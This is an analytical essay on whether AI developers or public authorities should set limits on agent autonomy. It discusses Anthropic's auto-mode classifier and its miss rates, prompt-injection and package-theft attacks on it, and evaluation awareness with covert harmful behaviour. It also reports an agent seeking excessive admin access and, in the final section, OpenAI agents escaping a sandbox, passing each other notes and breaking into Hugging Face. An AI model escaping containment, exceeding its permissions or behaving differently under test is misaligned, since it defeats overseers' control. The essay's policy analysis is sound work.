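# Expertise asymmetry between AI developers and public authorities over autonomy decisions

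## Autonomy decisions and the knowledge they require

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions such as running code, browsing websites, sending messages and starting other programs. Unlike a chatbot, which waits after each answer, an agent can continue by itself, so somebody has to decide how far it may go before a person approves the next step. For the most capable systems, called frontier models, the developer mostly makes this decision. The developer is the company that trains and runs the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

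Developers know their AI systems far better than any government does, but they also make money when customers let agents run longer with fewer interruptions. Public authorities, meaning state bodies with a mandate to set, check or enforce limits on AI systems, are responsible for public safety but see mainly what developers show them. Judging how much freedom is safe takes more than knowledge of the model, so developers' greater expertise does not by itself show that only they can make that judgement, though this is a common conclusion.

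An *autonomy decision* is a decision on what an AI system may do, for how long and with what access, without a human approving each step. An *autonomy ceiling* is an upper limit that someone other than the system sets on that freedom. This definition excludes limits that agents place on themselves. For example, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that on complex tasks the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupt it. This behaviour is useful, but it provides no protection when the agent fails to stop, whereas a ceiling, such as a network rule the agent cannot change, still applies.

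*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement. Autonomy in this sense is something people choose, and it is separate from capability. A very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can be left to run all night on a simple job. The paper distinguishes five levels by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver's consent is needed only in certain risky situations, and an observer can do little more than watch.

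Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. The definition of an autonomy decision covers both, because an agent that runs for a day with access to a company's servers could do much more harm than one that runs for a day with a calculator.

### A coding agent left alone for a day

Suppose a developer sells businesses a coding agent that can edit files freely but needs a programmer's approval each time it uses the network, whether to download a package or send code somewhere. The developer now wants to offer a setting in which the agent runs unattended for a day and holds deployment credentials, which let it put new code on the live servers that a business's customers use.

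The model stays the same, but its network actions no longer wait for anyone's approval, the run lasts twenty-four hours, and a mistake can reach the live service. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, the programmer goes from approver to observer. Agreeing to all of this is an autonomy decision, and so is agreeing to a limited version, such as one that runs for six hours instead of twenty-four, has credentials only for a test server, or needs a person to approve any deletion of data. Each of those limits is an autonomy ceiling, and the customer, the developer or a public authority could set it.

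Anthropic made a decision of nearly this kind in August 2026. Until then, Claude Code had by default asked users before it ran commands or modified files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people got tired of clicking and stopped paying close attention. They could confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that takes some upkeep, or switch off all the prompts, which Anthropic called unsafe in most situations. The new default, announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), replaces the user's approval with a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). It checks each action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

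The commercial motive for autonomy is clear. Vorwerck (2026) wrote in *Running auto mode in production*, on Anthropic's site, that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans ship about 25% more code changes than others, though heavy users may just be more likely to turn it on.

There was also evidence on safety. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic then had a vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and insert one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier stopped 800 commands that a human had let through, and humans stopped 6 that the classifier had let through. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about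 5% after fifty or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than programmers with a real project at stake. Even so, the gap is large, and it counts against the assumption that requiring human approval is always safer. But Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live production infrastructure themselves. Leaving an AI alone for a day with deployment credentials is what that advice warns against, so the hypothetical decision goes further than the real one.

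### Who decides at present

Anthropic decided to make auto mode the default in Claude Code. It announced the change on 7 August and switched auto mode on for most individual and team plans on 14 August. Two outside firms had tested the classifier. Customers can set tighter limits on autonomy than Anthropic chose: an administrator can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation, and a user can leave it with a keystroke. There was no public licence for Anthropic to obtain.

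Three public bodies come up most often in discussions of who might set or check such limits. Two are safety institutes, which are government bodies that test frontier models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before and after release and reports its findings to policymakers. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI's access depends on developers' goodwill, and that it lapsed for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies finished their own reviews.

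The US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently CAISI), a division of the Commerce Department that assesses the safety of new models. It too depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and issues no licences. It has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

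The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Unlike AISI and CAISI, it can legally require them to provide information, but the Act does not require them to get its approval before releasing a model.

Developers work under rules they write themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, is a company document that ties safeguards to what a model can do. In November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to the British Prime Minister about the risks of AI systems that help to build their successors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, they warned that developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often cannot check whether developers stay within that limit.

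This applies to a developer's own use of its models as much as to the products it sells. Inc. Russia also reports, citing the letter, that companies increasingly run their strongest models in-house for months before release, and that some of these models may never reach the market. An average OpenAI researcher now directs agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year, although such figures come largely from developers' own estimates. If the developer in the example first lets its agent work alone for a day on its own servers, that is also an autonomy decision, and one that no customer would see.

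OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such decision. The company reports that it gave some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, then paused access after seeing unwanted behaviour that its earlier tests had not captured. It wrote new tests based on what it had observed, added monitoring of whole runs instead of single actions, and restored limited access. These steps seem sensible, but OpenAI took them all on its own judgement, including deciding that the fixes were good enough, and the public learned of them afterwards.

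Governments have mostly responded with requests. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister asks AI companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation. In the United States, the accord that leading developers signed with the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether systems work as their designers intended. An auditor with that brief could tell the developer in the example whether its agent behaves as planned, but the brief doesn't cover whether the plan should include deployment credentials.

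Some proposals are more formal. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which a third-party body would issue to a developer to describe an agent's behavior and level of autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting the agents a company builds itself by risk, adopts the same five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that became a basis for both regulation and industry practice. The driving scale suggests that a shared vocabulary for autonomy is possible, but someone still has to judge which level is safe for which job.

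### Five questions inside one decision

That judgement looks like a single technical question, and much of the argument over who should make it treats it as one. For the coding agent it breaks into at least five:

1. What can the system do?
2. What does it tend to do?
3. Do the safeguards hold?
4. What would be damaged if they failed?
5. How much risk is acceptable?

Capability comes first because it limits everything else. Whoever decides how much autonomy to allow must know whether the agent can finish a day's work on live software, and whether it could do serious damage there, by accident or under an attacker's control. Developers clearly know more about this. They have watched the model through training, can test it whenever they like with any tool attached, and have usage data that nobody else has. In early 2026, Anthropic was able to compare an outside estimate with its own logs. The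 estimate was that Claude Opus 4.5 completed about half of the tasks that take a human nearly five hours. In the logs, 99.9% of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work ended within about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledged that the first figure measures task difficulty and the second measures how long the agent runs, but still concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. An authority with only the outside estimate could not have made or disputed that comparison.

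Capability also depends on what people connect to the model. The AI Security Institute lists tools added after release among the changes that can call for fresh testing. Deployment credentials seem to qualify, even though the model itself has not changed since the last test.

A system's tendencies are distinct from its capabilities. In one example from inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control over the account before a classifier caught the mismatch. No capability test would have revealed this, since any competent agent can assign either role. Learning about tendencies requires many records of the agent at work, especially of what it does when it is blocked, and developers hold those records. Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models, concedes that developers have more context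 for investigating their own training runs than third parties could feasibly build up.

Apollo's main interest is scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims. It argues, however, that finding out how scheming arises probably takes skills that building models does not teach, and that outside evaluators can gather those skills and apply them to several developers' models. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in saying this. But the argument is reasonable, and it means that developers' advantage in knowing models' tendencies comes more from access than from a better general understanding.

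The developer also starts out knowing more about the safeguards, because it built them, but outside testing was still useful. Apollo spent two weeks attacking Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples, Anthropic strengthened it, and the miss rate across Apollo's attack sets fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since the attacks were harsher than anything the agent would do unprompted. A second firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 unsuccessful attempts to hijack Claude models running in auto mode by planting instructions in the material the models read.

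The programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's announcement, accepts that the classifier is better than constant clicking. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and asks for more independent confirmation. He worries about an attack in which a project's instructions tell the agent to fetch a harmless-looking package before running the tests, and the package steals the data. He cannot see how any version of auto mode would stop that. He prefers to run agents where they have no access to anything that could cause harm, which would mean giving the agent in the example no deployment credentials.

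The developer has little advantage over public authorities in judging how much damage a failure would do. The same credentials might give access to a shoe shop's website or a hospital's booking system, and the developer may not know which. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot reliably link the separate requests a customer's agent sends into one session. It also cannot tell whether the financial trades Claude orders go through, or whether a person later reviews the results.

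Public authorities have some knowledge that AI developers lack, including a better view of who is attacking hospitals and how. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, and a planned law would require essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

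Authorities can also study models from several companies. The AI Security Institute has compared open models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, and found that recent open models match the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. An estimate of the attacks the coding agent might face over the next year should therefore account for the models attackers will be able to download, including those from the developer's competitors.

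Authorities could have this advantage, but they do not fully have it yet. The reporting duty is still a plan, and the British government has said only that it will examine a scheme for near misses, as Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reports. Even an authority that knows a great deal about attacks on hospitals may not know which hospitals have given credentials to a coding agent.

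Better knowledge of the model cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. The classifier that lets 11% of dangerous commands through is a great improvement on a tired programmer, but a new danger compared with an agent that has no credentials to misuse. No experiment shows which comparison is right, because that depends on how much the faster work is worth, who benefits from it, and who suffers when things go wrong. The developer and its customer gain from the day of unattended work, but if the live service is a hospital's booking system, much of the loss falls on patients, who were never asked to accept the risk.

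For a company's internal tools, it seems right to leave autonomy decisions to the developer and its customers, because they know the benefits best and a business is entitled to take risks with its own property. An authority seems to have little reason to care whether an agent wrecks a test server. The case for leaving the decision to them weakens as the harm spreads to people outside the contract. The developer's knowledge still helps to estimate the risk to those people, but it gives the developer no special standing to accept that risk for them.

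### Three ways of not knowing

"The government doesn't understand the technology" can describe several problems, which need different remedies. A simple test for telling them apart is whether the authority would know what it needs to know if the developer handed over every document it has about the agent, including all the test results, logs and code.

An *information gap* exists when the developer holds facts that the authority lacks. In the classifier experiment, for example, 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands got past the classifier, but Anthropic's announcement does not list them. A list would show whether they would have deleted a scratch folder or a customer database, which matters a good deal for the coding agent. A larger information gap exists during the months when a model runs inside a company before anyone outside hears of it.

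The remedy is disclosure, through legal requirements, contracts or outside inspection. Disclosure carries risks because internal documents can help competitors and attackers. Apollo Research suggests reducing these risks by having an independent reviewer read the sensitive material and report only the conclusion to the authority. The authority then has to trust the reviewer.

An *expertise gap* is a difference in the skill needed to interpret the facts, and it remains even after the developer shares its documents. An authority could have the complete log of the agent's day, thousands of steps long, and still miss a problem. OpenAI found with its long-running model that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would approve. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, similarly told the Associated Press that someone who checks only whether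 an agent booked a flight can miss a huge mistake along the way. The authority therefore has to follow the whole sequence and know what an ordinary one looks like. Engineers who have watched such runs for months know this from experience, but they have probably never written it down.

The authority needs people who can interpret the material it receives, whether it hires, trains or borrows them. Without such people, a legal right to information will not achieve much. More documents will not help, and a very large volume of them may make things worse.

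*Shared ignorance* covers what neither the developer nor the authority knows, so it would remain even if the developer handed over every document. A troublesome example is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model with this ability that is also capable of deception could appear harmless during testing and behave differently afterwards. The ability is growing. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward). It also reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed the awareness, which suggests that some good test results had depended on it. A clean record before release is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, for the developer as well as the authority.

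In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI's directors wrote of safety methods in general that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The directors were also unsure when, and by how much, AI progress would speed up.

Where developers and authorities both lack the knowledge an autonomy decision requires, research is the long-term remedy. In the meantime, it is sensible to set limits that do not depend on that knowledge, such as shorter runs, narrower credentials, and trials on a few systems where someone can stop the agent and undo what it did. OpenAI similarly argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that limited, monitored use has to reveal the rest. The argument has force, but a trial is itself an autonomy decision, and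 a trial on live servers includes the people who depend on them in the experiment.

The test leaves one awkward case. Neither Anthropic nor any authority knows what Anthropic's customers' agents are connected to, so strictly this counts as shared ignorance. But the customers know, so someone could ask them without any need for a research programme. A hospital that wants to give a coding agent its deployment credentials could take an afternoon to tell the developer and the health regulator what those credentials give access to, before the agent works unsupervised.

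## The argument that only developers can judge safe autonomy

A hospital can tell a developer what its deployment credentials give access to. It cannot tell anyone how the agent will behave once it holds them, and most of the evidence on that question is in the developer's hands. People often move straight from this to the conclusion that the developer should set the limits. The full argument has four premises:

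1. Whether a degree of autonomy is safe depends on detailed facts about the system, such as what it does when something blocks it and how often its safeguards miss.
2. Only developers have those facts and the skill to interpret them.
3. Whoever can judge a decision best should make it.
4. Developers' conflict of interest is small, or they can manage it.

If all four claims are true, developers should make autonomy decisions. The argument requires only that developers be better judges than anyone else, even if they are not good ones. Listing developers' mistakes therefore does not refute it, because an official who knew less might have made more.

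Those who come closest to making this argument each accept only part of it. Apollo Research accepts premise 2 only for what developers know about their own training runs. The economist Bryan Caplan defends a version of premise 3, but he was writing about economists and voters. President Trump favours something close to the conclusion. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 he asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing". But according to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, his emphasis is on winning the AI race with China, and he also chose a voluntary arrangement in which US intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release. That screening would make little sense if only developers could judge the models. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, which suggests it thinks outside testers can learn something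 useful.

### How much a limit depends on the details

Some limits require far more knowledge of the system than others. Choosing between a six-hour and a twenty-four-hour limit for the coding agent requires knowing how its error rate changes over a long run, but refusing it deployment credentials only requires knowing that a mistake made with them would reach the live service. Similarly, Willison prefers to run agents where they cannot harm anything, so he does not need to know whether the classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands or 2%.

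A defender of the argument can reply that such blunt limits also prevent useful work. The hospital might want an agent that can repair its booking system at three in the morning, and an agent without credentials can't do that. A body without detailed knowledge can't tell which freedoms are safe to grant, so it will have to forbid many useful ones.

This reply is correct, and it shows where premise 1 applies. The developer's knowledge matters much more for loosening the limits as far as is safe than for setting them well short of that point. A public authority could therefore set a cautious ceiling with modest knowledge and leave it to the developer to supply the details that would justify a higher one.

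### Judging work that one could not do

Premise 2 combines a claim about facts with a claim about skill. The claim about facts is largely true today, but partly because nobody makes developers share more. Some secrecy is justified, but a company cannot fairly cite its own secrecy as the reason nobody else may decide.

Skill is harder to hand over than documents. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the Cardiff University sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) distinguish *contributory expertise*, which is enough to add to a field, from *interactional expertise*, which is enough to talk interestingly with the people who do and to analyse their work. People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with practitioners, without doing the work themselves. Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that this understanding can be as good as a practitioner's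 for making technical judgements, and give as examples managers of technical projects, peer reviewers, and sports coaches who never played the sport. Car safety seems to be a similar case. The US road safety agency does not build cars, but it crashes them with dummies inside and sets national standards from the results.

Collins is his own best example. He is not a physicist, but from the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish maintained that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise (unwanted disturbance in the signal) to about the level LIGO needed, so the rest was a matter of making the instrument longer. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique the large detectors would need for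 enough light. It had not. Collins then asked whether some noise might depend on the configuration. "Of course," Barish replied, though he regarded this as tedious technical work, not a fundamental obstacle.

An official could ask much the same about the coding agent, such as whether it held deployment credentials during the tests and whether any test run lasted a whole day. An official does not need to be able to train a model to ask these questions. But Collins had based his case on the arguments of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist. An outsider's sharpest question may come from an insider who disagrees with management, and an official who meets only the company's policy staff may never hear it.

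Interactional expertise is also slow to acquire. Collins had spent nearly a decade in the field before he passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a test where judges compared written answers, and the test excluded mathematical questions. Collins and Evans suspect that the skill fades without regular contact with practitioners, which would matter a great deal in AI, where models change every few months. They add that a clear explanation of a science can make readers feel that they understand it when they do not, a mistake officials could easily make after reading a developer's well-written safety report. The theory's boldest claim is that a fluent outsider could become indistinguishable from a practitioner in conversation, but this is a conjecture that Collins and Evans themselves consider hard to prove or disprove.

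The premise is also difficult to apply within the developer, because the executive who approves a day of unattended work probably did not train the model or build the classifier. Collins and Evans observe that managers of large scientific projects generally lack contributory expertise in the many fields they coordinate. They rely instead on *referred expertise*, the experience of having contributed to a related field. If that is enough for an executive, it could be enough for an official with a similar background. A defender might answer that the executive can easily ask the engineers, who want to help. That is a real advantage, but an authority can also gain access to the engineers without learning to build a model.

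People who are neither developers nor officials have some of the skill needed to judge the agent. After the Chernobyl disaster, radioactive fallout contaminated hill farms in Cumbria, England. Collins and Evans discuss a study by Brian Wynne, who found that local farmers knew things about how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills that were directly relevant to limiting the damage. Government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Similarly, the hospital's technicians could not build an AI model, but they know what stops working when the booking system goes down.

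According to Collins and Evans, two groups can combine their knowledge if just one of them becomes fluent in the other's field and takes responsibility for combining the two. A developer could do this if it learned enough about hospitals, but so could a health regulator that learned enough about AI, and the regulator already knows more about hospitals than the developer does.

Perhaps nobody has the skill to judge safe autonomy for much more capable systems. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could be catastrophic, told TVW that companies are trying to build AI far smarter than all humans and that "we don't know how to do that safely". This has little bearing on today's coding agents, which developers know a good deal about. A theory of expertise can show that outsiders could judge well, but not that any particular outsider does. The evidence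 for how often outsiders have judged well is in the historical record.

### Knowing best and being in charge

Even if developers are the best judges of safe autonomy, it does not follow that they should decide. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the step from knowing best to having the right to rule the *expert/boss fallacy*.

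As Estlund himself wrote in an earlier essay, if some people know what society ought to do, that seems a strong reason to give them the power to see that it happens, even if other moral considerations might outweigh it. His later book uses medicine to show that knowledge alone does not give someone this authority. A doctor usually knows best what is wrong with a patient, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. The hospital that buys the coding agent has given the developer this kind of consent, but its patients have not.

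Most people have never consented to their government either, so Estlund needs another test for authority. He proposes that a justification for power must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, which excludes the views of people who are, for instance, crazy or vicious. In the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006), he applied this test to the idea of giving economists extra votes. Even if the economists know best, some reasonable citizens could doubt it, which is enough to defeat the justification. A reasonable person could also doubt that a company is the best judge of its own product.

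Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that if it is arrogant to boss people around because one knows better, doing so without knowing better must be more arrogant. He added in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test comes close to a circular defence of democracy.

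Caplan has a point about numbers, and Estlund's theory allows for it. Estlund argues that if only fairness mattered, a society could flip a coin instead of voting, since everyone would have the same zero chance of affecting the result. He compares democracy to trial by jury. A verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to find the truth. If juries decided at random, it would be hard to see why anyone should respect their verdicts. A public authority therefore needs some competence as well as a mandate, but it does not need to be the most accurate judge available.

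A defender of developers can give a better reply than Caplan's by pointing out that Estlund is writing about the state, which commands people. A developer that lets its agent run all day commands nobody, and companies do not normally need permission to act. On this view, the public authority has to justify its power over the developer. That seems right when the agent runs on the company's own test server, but a developer that imposes a risk on a hospital's patients has to justify doing so too.

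The political scientist Robert Dahl came to a similar view by considering nuclear weapons. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile, Dahl (1985) examines *guardianship*, the rule of a small elite with the knowledge and virtue to pursue the public good. He chose nuclear weapons because few subjects seem to favour guardianship more, since they are extraordinarily complex and mistakes could kill millions. But Dahl argues that whether a risk is acceptable depends on the probability of each outcome, on how one values the outcomes, and on whether one would rather pursue the best of them or avoid the worst. Technical knowledge helps with the probabilities. The other two are moral judgments, and Dahl sees no reason to think that the people who make nuclear policy are especially good at them. He suspects that their specialisation may even dull their moral sense.

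Premise 3 is plausible for the probabilities but much less plausible for the rest. A developer might correctly estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that its unattended agent will bring down a hospital's booking system. That estimate is useful, but it cannot show whether patients should accept that risk so that the hospital gets its software updates sooner.

Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, objects to Dahl that governing requires virtues and competences that some people will inevitably have more of than others. That may be true, but it is no reason to expect those people to work at AI companies. Dahl's criticism also applies to public experts, including the staff of a safety institute. An engineer at AISI has no better claim than one at OpenAI to decide what risk patients should bear. If Dahl is right, that choice belongs with people who answer to the public.

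### When to believe a developer

Politicians and officials who decide how much risk to accept still need an estimate of that risk, and the developer's estimate will often be the best informed. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between rival experts without becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence: the rivals' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the rivals' expertise (including formal credentials), the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records.

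An official may be unable to check the error rates behind a developer's claim that its coding agent can safely work alone for a day with deployment credentials. But Goldman points out that a listener can learn from how a debate goes without following all of it. If one side answers every objection and the other cannot, the first probably knows more. An official can find out, for instance, whether the developer has an answer to Willison's worry about data-stealing packages. Goldman cautions that smooth delivery is a poor guide, because skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are. A large company can afford to hire such debaters. Goldman's layperson also hears from two experts, while an official often hears only from the developer and so has no debate to judge.

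The official could look for other experts who agree. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when this helps. Under that rule, evidence for a claim is as strong as the ratio between its probability if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false. Let H be the claim that the agent is safe, D the developer's statement that it is, and E an outside evaluator's agreement. The combined strength of D and E is:

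P(D and E | H) / P(D and E | not H) = [P(D | H) / P(D | not H)] × [P(E | D and H) / P(E | D and not H)]

Suppose, hypothetically, that the developer calls a safe agent safe 90% of the time and an unsafe one safe 60% of the time. The first ratio is then 1.5, and an official who began at even odds should now be 60% confident that the agent is safe. If the evaluator backs the developer 80% of the time whether or not the agent is safe, the second ratio is 1, and the official should remain at 60%. If the evaluator instead agrees 80% of the time when the agent is safe but only 20% of the time when it is not, the official's confidence should rise to about 86%.

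The value of an evaluation therefore depends on whether the evaluator would have noticed if the developer was wrong. An evaluator who reads only the developer's summary probably would not, and adding more evaluators who do the same would not help. Apollo Research made its own attacks on Anthropic's classifier, so its findings are independent evidence.

Credentials are weaker evidence in such a young field. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone understands how models work, but not that they can foresee how an unattended agent will affect a hospital.

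Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence. A claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people can calculate when the next solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe, but everyone there can see on the day whether the astronomers were right. Before a release, a developer could similarly publish how often it expects the agent to do something destructive in its first three months. If its forecasts repeatedly proved right, officials who could not follow its reasoning would still have grounds to trust it.

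However, someone other than the developer would have to be able to count the destructive actions, and at present the developer keeps the logs. A good record on small mishaps is also weak evidence about rare disasters, or about a new model that is much more capable than the last.

A layperson can discover experts' interests more easily than most of this. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The difference does not prove that money distorted anyone's judgement, because the companies may have backed more promising drugs or left bad results unpublished. But a reader who cannot tell which happened has reason to be more cautious about a favourable result that a company paid for.

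### What developers stand to gain

Dahl's guardians were supposed to have virtue as well as knowledge, and premise 4 requires something similar of developers. They do not need to be perfectly virtuous, but their interests must not distort their judgement so much that their knowledge is no longer useful. Developers have at least five conflicts of interest.

The most obvious incentive for developers to allow more autonomy is revenue, which grows when agents run for longer, especially if customers pay by usage. Competition makes this worse, because a cautious developer that doesn't let its agents run for a day may lose customers to a rival that does. Once the rival has taken that risk, the cautious developer is tempted to decide that the risk is acceptable.

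The stock market also puts pressure on developers. Google's parent company and Meta already have public shareholders, and a developer that hopes to list its shares will want to show growth first. Postponing a product over a safety concern could lower a company's share price. Listing is also useful because it requires companies to disclose material risks to investors, although a risk to patients may not be material to shareholders.

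Staff equity extends the developer's conflict of interest to its safety team. Technology companies often pay people partly in shares or options, so a researcher who recommends delaying a launch may reduce the value of their own savings. Separating safety researchers from the sales department does little to fix this if both groups own the same stock.

The fifth conflict, which has less to do with money, is that developers judge their own past work. Anthropic commissioned the study that favoured its own classifier, and OpenAI judged its own fixes to its long-running model. Both companies may have been right. But staff who find a serious fault at that stage have to conclude that they or a colleague made a mistake, and most people are slow to do that even when they own no shares in the company.

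The best defence of premise 4 is that developers also have strong reasons to be careful. A developer whose agent wrecks a customer's servers will lose that customer and probably others. Anthropic published its classifier's miss rate, and OpenAI paused a model that no customer was using, so conflicts of interest do not determine every decision.

These incentives work best when customers notice the harm and can trace it to the agent. They are weaker if stolen patient records surface a year later, or if the losses fall on thousands of strangers who have no contract with the developer. They also fail when the damage exceeds what the company could pay. The premise is therefore more believable for ordinary commercial uses, where customers can look after themselves, than for the decisions that give the public most reason to worry.

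Developers could try to manage their conflict of interest by inviting outsiders in, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent evaluation firms. But as the Associated Press points out, the companies can limit those firms' access and dispense with their evaluations. An arrangement that the developer can end at will is some evidence of good intentions, but it offers little protection if those intentions change. Economists have formally studied when a conflict of interest outweighs better information, and the answer depends on how far the two parties' interests diverge.

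### When the authority is the ignorant party

Developers' conflict of interest does not by itself mean that public authorities should decide instead. Authorities do not sell AI, but having no stake in sales does not qualify them to judge how much autonomy is safe, just as building a model does not qualify a developer. An authority that doesn't understand an agent can do harm by allowing it too much autonomy or too little.

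The blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes the philosopher Jason Brennan's answer to Estlund's charge that rule by the well-informed commits the expert/boss fallacy. Brennan agrees that expertise is not a sufficient reason to give someone power over others, but he argues that incompetence can be a reason to withhold it. He had ignorant voters in mind, but the principle also applies to an ignorant regulator, who has much more power over other people than a single voter does. Brennan and Estlund nearly agree on this point, since Estlund's jury also has to be reasonably good at its job.

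One danger is that the authority forbids something safe, or requires something that only looks safe. A regulator nervous about the coding agent might require a person to approve every command. But in Anthropic's study the classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did, so the rule could make the agent both slower and more dangerous. Such mistakes are hard to detect. If a hospital has to wait until Monday for a repair that an agent could have made on Saturday night, there is no accident to investigate, and probably nobody will record the loss.

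The other danger is false assurance. A hospital that sees a government approval may drop precautions it would otherwise have taken. If the officials gave that approval only because they found the developer's summary convincing, then by Goldman's reasoning it added nothing to the evidence, but the hospital will treat it as a second opinion. After an accident, the developer can also point out that the government agreed.

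Authorities also have their own interests. Officials at CAISSI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and the Associated Press describes critics' concern that this could lead CAISSI to soften its findings out of deference to the industry. Others argue that the closer relationship might bring CAISSI more prominence and money. TVW quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". He was talking about control of the information people receive, not licences for agents, but his worry is a reason to be careful about giving any single body the power to approve AI systems.

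An authority still cannot safely wait until it understands everything, because the developer goes on making the decision in the meantime. Collins and Evans note that politics moves faster than scientific agreement, so governments have to decide which experts to trust before the experts have settled their disputes.

An authority in this position can at least avoid giving false assurance. If it could not examine the coding agent properly, it can refuse approval and publish the reason. The hospital will then know that it has only the seller's judgement to rely on.

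## How well developers and outsiders have judged these systems

If a hospital has only the seller's judgement to rely on, it matters how often sellers have been right. Since 2025 there have been several chances to compare what developers believed about their agents with what the agents did. Most came from tests in which a developer or an outside evaluator switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. In each case someone had decided how long the agents would run and what they could access, so the tests also record autonomy decisions.

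### What OpenAI knew, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking skill got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. The company had expected each agent to work in isolation, with no direct access to the internet. It had set up an internal service for installing software packages, partly to reduce contact with the outside, and the agents escaped through that service.

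Signs of trouble had appeared two months earlier. On 8 May, in a training run, an agent whose task depended on online files it could not open tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service. Within a week, agents were using the service to leave each other notes. By 26 May some had got online through it, and around that time an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access.

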